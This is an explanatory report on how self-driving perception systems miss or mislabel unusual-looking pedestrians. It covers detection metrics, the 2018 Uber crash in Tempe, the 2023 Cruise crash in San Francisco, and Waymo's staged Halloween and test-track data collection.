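# Edge-case failures in self-driving perception: unusually dressed pedestrians and other rare appearances, and how developers find and fix them

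## How a self-driving car recognises a person, and why rare appearances cause errors

A self-driving car finds people through its perception system, the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects with positions, types and speeds. The central part of that software is a detector, a trained model that locates and labels objects in the sensor data. Engineers train it on a large set of recordings in which human workers have marked the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They adjust the model until its output matches those marks, instead of writing down what a person looks like. The detector works well on pedestrians who resemble the ones in the recordings, but it can work much less well on a child in a costume, a road worker in reflective strips or a woman pushing a bicycle. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the driver-assistance feature that brakes an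 ordinary car when it detects an imminent collision, has the same weakness.

Engineers call these situations edge cases. Each is uncommon, and a detector can fail on many of them while its test scores stay excellent.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and produced one of the most detailed public accounts of how a self-driving system works. The design is old and Uber later changed parts of it, but the order of the steps is still a good guide. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb some way ahead of the car.

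Three kinds of sensor detect her. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance to whatever reflected them. The single lidar unit on the roof of Uber's car covered a full circle to over 100 metres. Radar does the same with radio waves. Uber's car had eight radars, which reached 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wide one. It also had eleven cameras. Each kind of sensor can fail. Danny Atsmon, who runs the simulation company Cognata, explained in MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* that lidar does not register glass, radar responds mainly to metal, and pictures can fool cameras.

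The detector then has to separate the woman's returns from those of the road, the kerb and the parked cars. If it fails to detect her, the later steps have nothing to work on. Clothing alone can cause a missed detection. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow. His team concluded that its developers had apparently trained it without rain or construction zones, so its training data included yellow road signs but hardly any people wearing yellow. Koopman gives no failure rate for that system, so the case shows how such errors can arise but not how often they do.

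The system then classifies each object. Uber's software labelled objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or, if unknown, "other". A system can mislabel a person because of what they wear or carry. Koopman gives the example of a student wearing a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign. A system might report a pedestrian, a stop sign or both, and the car's behaviour depends on which report takes priority. Some labelling errors are harmless because a system can also steer around a solid object without classifying it.

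Tracking joins the detections from successive moments into one moving object and calculates its heading and speed. A label that keeps changing can make it harder to predict where the object will go. Whenever Uber's software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions for that prediction. If a person's outline fell between two categories, the software could therefore repeatedly lose the evidence that she was moving across the road.

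Path prediction also depended on the label. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software assigned goals by object type. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could extrapolate a crossing path from her speed while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The software might therefore predict that the woman in the road would ride along the next lane or stand still, even though the sensors measured her position quite accurately.

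The software's last step was to decide whether to brake. If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan. It treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car covers about 20 metres in that second. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms.

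Current systems divide the work differently. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, once used separate models for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company has since moved to fewer and larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets out the parts:

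- an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects;
- a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead;
- a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car;
- a separate layer that checks the proposed path.

The encoder also passes on embeddings, long lists of numbers that carry more detail than a label does. In principle, a wrong label should therefore do less harm than it did in Uber's design, though this is inferred from Waymo's own description, without measurements to support it. Waymo has stopped short of using a single model to turn pixels into steering. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's reason is that even very large models still hallucinate, and a car on the road cannot retry after a mistake.

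### What a score of 99% can hide

A detector attaches a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, to everything it reports. Developers pick a threshold, and the software discards reports that score below it. Two quantities then describe the performance. The detection rate is the share of real objects that the detector reports (the technical literature calls it recall). Precision is the share of its reports that correspond to a real object:

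detection rate = correct reports ÷ real objects

precision = correct reports ÷ all reports

The table gives the results at three thresholds for an invented test with 100,000 pedestrians, 500 of whom (0.5%) look unusual in some way.

| Threshold | Ordinary people found (of 99,500) | Unusual people found (of 500) | Overall detection rate | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98,850 | 150 (30%) | 99.0% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
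| 0.3 | 99,200 | 275 (55%) | 99.5% | 5,000 | 95.2% |
| 0.1 | 99,400 | 400 (80%) | 99.8% | 40,000 | 71.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 99% of all pedestrians but misses 70% of the unusual ones, who make up half a percent of the population and account for 350 of the 1,000 misses. If the developers fixed the fault so that the detector found unusual pedestrians as often as everyone else, the overall detection rate would rise only from 99.0% to about 99.3%. If the detector missed all 500 unusual pedestrians, the rate would still be 98.9%. Someone who watches only the overall rate is unlikely to notice either change.

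Researchers often report average precision (AP) instead, because it does not depend on one choice of threshold. They lower the threshold step by step, note the precision p at each detection rate r, and take the area under the resulting curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

A perfect detector has an average precision (AP) of 1. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the real object's box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. AP addresses the threshold problem but not the subgroup problem, because it still pools every member of a category.

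Real data show the same effect. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tested a vehicle detector on Waymo's public dataset of 1,150 driving scenes. Its average precision (AP) was 0.895 on all vehicles and 0.900 on those between 3 and 7 metres in size, 96% of the total. On vehicles of 7 metres or more, such as trucks and trailers, it was only 0.602. When vehicles were sorted by estimated rareness, every model tested detected a smaller share of the rarer ones. These figures cannot be applied to pedestrians, because they are for vehicles and size is only a stand-in for rareness, but a high average score can hide poor detection of unusual-looking pedestrians in the same way.

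In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 lets the system detect 250 more unusual pedestrians and 550 more ordinary ones, but it also adds 39,000 false reports. Some of those would be posters, reflections or shop-window mannequins.

In a well-known example from 2017, researchers at Cognata found that image-recognition software using an ordinary camera mistook a picture of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. *Simulations help explain why autonomous vehicles do stupid things* (Teschler, 2017) describes the same confusion with a bicycle painted on an SUV. A car that acted on such a mistake might brake unnecessarily. Most self-driving cars avoid the error by combining sensors, as MIT Technology Review notes. Lidar would measure one flat panel where the camera image suggests several bodies. But a rule that rejects a camera detection because the measured shape looks wrong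 could also reject a real person whose costume changes their shape.

Needless braking is dangerous because other drivers do not expect it. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article on emergency braking, describes an investigation that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened in 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. In some cases the truck stopped completely in its lane. Truckers have also blamed false activations on the shadow of an overpass. Developers who raise the threshold, or add a delay as Uber did, are responding to a real hazard, but much of the added risk falls on the people whom the detector reports with the least confidence.

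### Edge cases, the long tail, and rare versus hard

An edge case is a rare situation or appearance that a system was not designed or trained to handle well. People in the industry disagree about which part of that definition matters. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that edge cases are odd examples a driver is unlikely to meet in regular driving. Koopman ties the term to the training data, so a heavy winter coat is an edge case for a model trained only on summer recordings, however common such coats are in January. His definition is more useful for finding faults, but it is partly circular. He counts nearly every mistake by a working car as an edge case, so engineers can't use the definition to predict where to look.

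The related term "out-of-distribution" means unlike the examples a model was trained on. Koopman distinguishes data far outside the training set, such as a frozen road for a model trained only on dry and wet ones, from data that fall into a gap between familiar clusters, such as a damp road after the rain has stopped. Edge cases can also consist entirely of familiar parts. Any adequate training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a car should respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign than to a worker who is holding the sign up and may turn it to "slow".

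The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. Invented numbers show why the long tail is hard to cover by collecting data. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd appearance, and each occurs in one pedestrian in a million. Together they account for one pedestrian in a thousand, so a busy taxi fleet would encounter such people every day. A training set of 100,000 pedestrians would contain about a hundred of them, but roughly nine in ten of the 1,000 kinds would not appear in it at all.

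Most research on long tails concerns rare categories. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo instead studied rare members of common categories, such as pedestrians in Halloween costumes, which they call the intra-class long tail. These cases are hard to find because a costumed child and an office worker are both labelled "pedestrian", so counting labels doesn't show how many costumes there are.

The same paper separates rare objects from hard ones. A detector misreads a rare object, such as someone in a dinosaur costume 15 metres ahead in daylight, because its training data contained too few similar examples. A hard object is ambiguous in itself, often because it is far away or mostly hidden, like an ordinary pedestrian 80 metres off behind a parked van. Statisticians call the uncertainty from rarity epistemic and the uncertainty from ambiguity aleatoric, and more data can reduce only the first. To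 find rare vehicles, the team took those on which several separately trained detectors disagreed, then set aside as hard any with 200 or fewer lidar points or at a distance of 50 metres or more. The remaining vehicles were close and well measured, so the disagreement probably came from unfamiliarity. Spending on more photographs of costumes may fix the first problem, but the second calls for better sensors, a better vantage point or a slower car.

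### Driverless taxis and automatic emergency braking

Two kinds of vehicle run this software, and they differ so much that a result for one seldom applies to the other. A driverless taxi has to handle the whole journey. It usually carries cameras, lidar and radar, and its operator employs remote assistants who can advise the car when it meets something confusing, so Koopman regards today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver. But an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, which is too slow to help when someone steps out 30 metres ahead. The car also has to request help, and machine-learning models tend to be over-confident on unfamiliar input. The car may therefore give an oddly dressed person a wrong label with high confidence, when a low score would have raised a warning.

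AEB has a much narrower job. It uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect that a crash is close, and brakes if the driver has not (*US to Require New Cars to Have Emergency Braking Systems by 2029*, Claims Journal, 2024). The driver remains responsible throughout. Some driver-assistance cars rely on cameras alone, and *ADAS Vision Risk Assessment* (Cummings, Bauchwitz and Kang, 2022) cites an estimate that camera-only pedestrian detection might prevent just 30% of avoidable pedestrian deaths. Darkness weakens detection further, and about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night. In the group's earlier track trials with an orange cone, the car did not recognise the cone at all in many runs. In other runs, it often detected the cone and labelled it correctly but took no action.

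A 2024 US federal standard requires new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake automatically for them at speeds up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The original deadline was September 2029, but NHTSA has proposed moving it to September 2031, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The dispute over the rule is partly about where to set the threshold for braking. The carmakers' association, which sued to block the rule, says that without substantial changes it would make cars brake unpredictably.

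### The find-and-fix loop

Each time developers discover a failure, they collect more examples of the same kind, label them, retrain the model, test it and release the new version. They may learn of the failure from a crash, a rider's complaint, a simulation or an automated search of recordings. At Waymo, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Engineers extract the relevant data, large offline models label it, and the retrained software goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the road. Much of the work is choosing which data to keep. Laura Major, the chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, has said that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Koopman cautions that retraining sometimes fails to remove the intended fault, and that the supply of new edge cases is practically endless.

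## Two crashes involving people the software misread: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023

Developers sometimes learn of a failure only from a crash, and two crashes have left unusually detailed public records. The Uber test car described above killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path, then dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. The records only partly support calling these crashes perception failures.

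### Tempe: from first detection to impact

The main source is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, with an employee in the driver's seat. Herzberg was crossing from the left, 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car, but street lamps lit the road. When police repeated the approach a few nights later, at very low speed, the officer driving could see a similarly dressed colleague from about 190 metres.

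Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 107 metres ahead. The car's log shows what followed.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; clear of the car | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | Software treats her as a new object with no history |
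| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Label persists, so software uses her recent positions and a vehicle's usual goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane | Software drops her history at every change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | New label, so no history |
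| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label persists |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Steering round her is no longer possible; the one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Delay ends; an alert sounds and software plans a gentle slowdown |
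| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The fall in speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

The system detected an object at her position from 5.6 seconds before the crash until impact, but it never labelled that object a pedestrian, and its prediction of her path depended on the label. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would follow her lane like a vehicle or bicycle. Neither prediction included sideways movement. At an ordinary walking pace she would have covered nearly 3 metres in two seconds, more than half the width of a lane there, so even a short unbroken record of her positions should have shown that she was crossing.

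The other flaw was the assumption about crosswalks. In one passage the NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label to the absence of a crosswalk. In its more careful analysis, it found that the software could identify pedestrians but did not count crossing the road among the goals of a person away from a crosswalk. More training pictures of people pushing bicycles might therefore have corrected the label without removing the assumption. Jaywalking was not rare. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained them for such encounters, using motorised dummies as jaywalkers.

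### Why the car hardly slowed

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. It then began the one-second braking delay without alerting the operator to it.

When the second was up, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

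The limits themselves were tight. Uber capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up, known as jerk, at 5 m/s³. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the car had left. A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows how much this mattered. Had the car braked within both limits from the first moment of the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at somewhere between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39. With the full 7 m/s² available at once, the impact speed v would follow from

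v² = u² − 2as = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64,

which gives about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph. Real brakes need a moment to build up pressure, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Still, these rules had no bearing on whether the system could recognise a person, and they probably made the impact much harder than it had to be.

### The operator and the disabled factory brakes

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to cover such gaps, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. It names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

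It also treats her distraction as predictable. People supervise automation badly when it rarely fails, and she had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

The Volvo also came with its own AEB, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its AEB avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a person walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a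 British vehicle-testing body, supplied better evidence by driving the same model at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

An ordinary driver-assistance feature might therefore have outperformed an experimental self-driving system on this task. But the comparison covers only one scenario, and Volvo's stated maximum speed for the pedestrian function was 43 mph, almost exactly the car's speed at the critical moment.

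### Uber's changes and its rerun of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed nine months later. By then it had changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. It had also removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. Volvo's AEB now stayed on. Uber went back to two employees per car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the employee at the wheel looked away. It confined testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the lower speed considerably reduced the danger even without better perception.

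To check its software changes, Uber reran the crash on a September 2018 version. It told investigators that the new software detected Herzberg and labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The company also said the software predicted that she would cross and would have started braking early enough to prevent the collision.

How much this proves depends on what Uber fed into the software. In a log replay, engineers run recorded sensor data through a new version and look at its output. The test is valid until the point where the new version would act differently, because until then the car would have been in the same place and recorded the same data. After that, the recording no longer applies. If the car had braked, it would have recorded Herzberg from farther back, and she might have hurried or stopped. To test what would have happened next, engineers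 need a simulation in which they model the car's motion and guess at the person's.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber ran "the sensor data from the crash", while the final report says it simulated the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. Real sensor data would test whether the new detector recognised her, whereas an idealised pedestrian in a simulated street would mainly test the prediction and braking. Both documents report Uber's own result, and neither mentions anyone repeating the test independently.

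Even a faithful replay tests only one encounter. Software that failed in half of all encounters with people pushing bicycles would still pass such a test half the time. Uber's engineers also knew this case thoroughly by September, and the public record does not show whether they had trained the new detector on the crash recording itself. If they had, a correct label would be little evidence that the software would recognize the next person with a bicycle. The September version also included other changes, so the rerun cannot show which change made the difference. A failed replay would have been more informative than a pass, because it would have proved that the fault remained.

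Replaying a crash also cannot reveal needless braking, because braking for a real person is warranted. Uber reported no rise in false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph after it removed the delay. It was still unknown whether the same software would have braked for shadows and signposts at 45 mph.

### San Francisco: losing a person at close range

After its crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The law firm's report includes Exponent's analysis, partly redacted. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges Exponent's several timelines into one, and the figures here are Exponent's as cited in that paper. Neither firm was disinterested, unlike the NTSB. The law professor Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors.

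At about 9.30 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Shortly after the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The software predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, during the 2.6 seconds she was in it. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because of oncoming traffic, and the Nissan hit her without braking.

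Exponent found that the perception system had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian up to that point, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Nearly two seconds before the collision, the software was already predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a crash, but it did not respond because it did not account for collisions between other road users.

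| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Response of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph | Holds its speed at about 17.6 mph; a camera records the collision |
| −2.0 | She has not yet separated from the Nissan | Drops continuous tracking; picks her up only intermittently after this |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | Speeds up slightly |
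| −0.41 | – | Predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.25 | – | Commands steering and braking for "occupied space" |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Continues braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | – |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph | Begins to pull over |
| 5.8 | A wheel has been spinning against her legs | Enters a degraded mode and slows |
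| 8.8 | The car stops for good | – |

Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for brake lag. Cruise staff thought this an unreasonable standard, and one phrase they used was "insane hypothetical". They had a point about tracking, because few training sets can contain the outline of a body against the front of another car. But the software didn't need to recognise her to detect that a pedestrian it had been following for half a minute had just been hit in the next lane. Koopman argues that any of several signs, including the Nissan's hard braking, should have counted as a warning.

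The car braked for her without having classified her. It treated the occupied patch of road as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, which was safer than Uber's practice of assuming that an unknown object would stay still. But it braked so late that it slowed by no more than half a mile per hour before impact.

The car made a worse error in responding to the collision. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some types of collision and to pull over out of traffic after others. To determine which part of the car had been hit, the software relied on its tracking of nearby objects just before impact. That tracking had already failed, and at that range the car's own body hid much of the woman from the lidar. The software put her in the wrong place and classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered the pull-over response. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent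 also found that a mapping error about the car's own location contributed to the decision to move.

The car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so no human could have intervened. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact and saw a short recording of the woman being thrown onto the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the perception system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

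The car stopped dragging her when the software's wheel check registered a fault in the car's motion, because the resistance of her trapped body had made one wheel spin. Without that check, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. In the terms used earlier, she was both rare and hard, because her shape was unfamiliar and she was largely out of the lidar's reach. More training examples might have helped the camera to recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel, but they couldn't have let the lidar measure what lay beneath the bumper.

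### Cruise's safety recall

Cruise filed a safety recall in November 2023 for 950 installations of its driverless software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) places the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which identifies a collision and selects the response. To find out whether the fault could recur, the company spent about three weeks searching its past driving data and running simulations. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

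The estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten. If a fleet of 950 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year (an assumed figure), it would have one such collision every three months to two and a half years. It is nearly impossible to check for an event that rare by driving and waiting for it to happen, so simulation was the only practical test.

According to the filing, the updated car would have remained stationary after the collision on 2 October. Like Uber's claim, this covers only one crash, but it is narrower, because Uber claimed that its new software would have prevented the collision. Cruise's fix did nothing about the late braking or the lost tracking. The filing omits the number of simulated collisions, the failure rates before and after the update, and the number of cases in which the new version stayed put when it should have cleared the road. It describes the risky case as a collision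 with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but Koopman concludes from the commissioned reports that the woman was at least partly on the bonnet before the wheel reached her. If Cruise's simulations started with people lying in the road, they may have tested a slightly different event.

Cruise had made a similar promise a few months before. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, the company determined that the scenario would not recur after an update of 25 March 2023. The October crash does not contradict that, because the claim covered only that scenario and the cars could still fail in other ways.

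Regulators added little evidence of their own. Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars took enough care around pedestrians, a much broader question than what the cars do after hitting one. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary, counts 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in collisions and three in injuries. It quotes Cruise's statement about the update but describes no test by the agency. NHTSA closed the case partly because Cruise had stopped operating and no version of its software remained on public roads, so no later record will show whether the fix worked.

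### Perception, design or organisation

If the Tempe software had mislabeled Herzberg just as badly but kept her earlier positions, it would probably have detected a moving object on a collision course several seconds before impact. Even with the wrong labels, faster braking would have made the impact less severe, and an attentive operator could have prevented it. Correcting only the labels might also have prevented the crash, since the software could predict a crossing path for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The mislabeling was therefore a cause of Herzberg's death, but only because the rest of the design depended so heavily on correct labels.

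The NTSB put more weight on Uber's organisation than on the software's misclassification, which it expected in a developmental system. Its statement of probable cause doesn't mention the misclassification. It lists the operator's inattention first, then Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, and attributes both of Uber's failings to a weak safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

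The evidence for this explanation is unusually specific. That matters because an investigator can find a missing procedure after almost any accident, so such explanations can be too easy. The company trained its operators for jaywalkers but did not include jaywalking among the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. It also switched off the car's factory-installed automatic braking and then halved the crew. A competent safety review would very likely have questioned these choices.

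The perception explanation is stronger for San Francisco, where the software lost track of a person who was within its cameras' view. Yet Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, meaning that the components worked as Cruise had built them. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that comes from the limits of a design rather than a breakdown. Cruise could have addressed it with a better detector, but also with a rule that the car stay put after any impact if it had been tracking a pedestrian close by a few seconds earlier, or that it wait for a remote assistant before moving. Either rule would have had a drawback, because stationary Cruise cars had already blocked streets and hindered emergency crews in San Francisco, and the pull-over manoeuvre was meant to keep traffic clear. But a delay of a minute or two after a collision seems minor compared with the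 risk of driving over someone.

Cruise's best-documented organisational failures came after the injury and so cannot have caused it. By the morning of 3 October, the day after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning of 3 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise's safety management before the crash is much harder to judge than Uber's, because Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's safety engineering from their reviews.

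## Halloween costumes: staged data collection at Google and Waymo

Uber and Cruise learned about the worst faults in their software after a car had injured or killed someone. Developers can also collect data on unusually dressed people in advance by inviting them to walk past the sensors. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, did this with children in Halloween costumes in October 2015.

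### The parade at Google in 2015

Google employees brought their costumed families to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and the self-driving team asked them to spend time around its parked cars. Waymo's *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires* (2015), a short post about the event, says this gave the sensors and software "extra practice" at recognising children of all shapes and sizes. Autoblog's *Halloween provides teachable moments for self-driving cars* gives the only public figure for the number of trick-or-treaters, "dozens". The Christian Science Monitor's *How kids in Halloween costumes help improve Google's self-driving cars* (2015) dates the event to Saturday 31 October. That is probably wrong, because Digital Trends reports that Google's post appeared on 30 October, and Engadget's *Google's self-driving cars are more cautious around kids* (2015)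 places the event in the days before Halloween.

IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) mentions costumes including an Angry Bird, a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs, and a child dressed as a Minecraft character in spray-painted cardboard boxes. A Google spokesman told the magazine that the software sorted objects into four types (pedestrian, cycle, vehicle and other) and used the type to predict what each would do. The parade was meant to help a car recognize a child in a tall pointed hat by movement and basic shape, rather than mistake the child for a go-kart with a cone-shaped antenna. This is the most specific public explanation of what the recordings were for, but it describes what Google intended and does not report a test result.

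The post also says that Google taught its cars to drive more cautiously around children, who may dart into the road or be hidden behind parked cars. That only helps if the software recognises them as children. If it labels a child "other", the car may take no extra care, and a hat that adds 40 centimetres could make a child look like an adult. Google did not explain how the software told children from adults.

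Staging made sense at the time because one office party could supply more costumes than a whole Halloween of ordinary driving. Korosec (2015), in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*, reports that Google had 48 cars on public streets, which together averaged 10,000 to 15,000 autonomous miles a week. They would have covered about 2,000 miles a day at most, only a few of them on residential streets at dusk. Costumes are also more dangerous than their rarity over the year suggests, because nearly all of them appear on one evening, on dark streets full of children.

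### Staged encounters at Castle

Waymo also stages odd behaviour at Castle, a closed test site on a former air force base in Merced County, California. On a press tour, Consumer Reports watched employees nicknamed "fauxes" cycle, jaywalk and drive erratically around the test cars. Four of them played a careless moving crew and spilled boxes into the road. The car stopped short, waited for an oncoming vehicle to pass and drove round the boxes. The crew then repeated the scene twice with slightly different timing. Stephanie Villegas, who designed the site, would not say how many repetitions a test needs, but said her team continues until the car has learned what it should.

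The site keeps a stock of bicycles, skateboards, toys and dummies, according to Slate's *Google Built a Fake City for Its Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public-education website, describes people jumping out of canvas bags, lying down on skateboards or throwing stacks of paper in front of the sensors. The library had grown to more than 40,000 scenarios by 2020, according to a Waymo blog post from that year. Some came from crash statistics or encounters on public roads, and others from situations that employees had imagined but never seen.

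A person lying on a skateboard tests recognition, because the outline is as unfamiliar as any costume. Someone bursting out of a portable toilet looks like an ordinary pedestrian but leaves little time for detection, so that scene mostly tests reaction time.

Staff can only act out each scene a limited number of times, so engineers create variations of it in simulation. In the procedure Waymo (2022) describes, staff record the scene with real people, or with mannequins if using people would be too risky. Engineers then rebuild it in the simulator and change the other road users' positions or speeds until the car has to brake or swerve urgently. They compare the software's response with that of a model of a human driver who is never distracted or tired. Waymo reports that its software matched or beat this model overall, but gives no separate result for people who look unusual.

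Changing positions and speeds in a staged scene tests the car's prediction and braking but adds no new appearances, because every variation contains the same person in the same clothes. To vary the clothes, engineers have to stage more recordings or generate the sensor data, as Waymo later did with a simulated dinosaur costume.

### Inflatable dinosaurs in Arizona in 2019

In October 2019 Waymo published footage from one of its cars in Arizona that showed people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. In the accompanying text, Waymo repeated the idea behind the 2015 parade, that a system learns to detect pedestrians "in their many appearances" from experience, which by then amounted to 10 million miles on public roads. It also made the new claim that when a car meets something unfamiliar, such as a group of dinosaurs dancing on a corner, the system recognises that something strange is going on and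 "we proceed more cautiously".

This kind of caution is valuable because it doesn't depend on the car correctly identifying what it sees. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². It stops in about 14.5 metres from 25 mph and about 6.6 metres from 15 mph. Slowing down by 10 mph in advance therefore more than halves the distance it needs to stop if someone in a dinosaur costume steps into the road.

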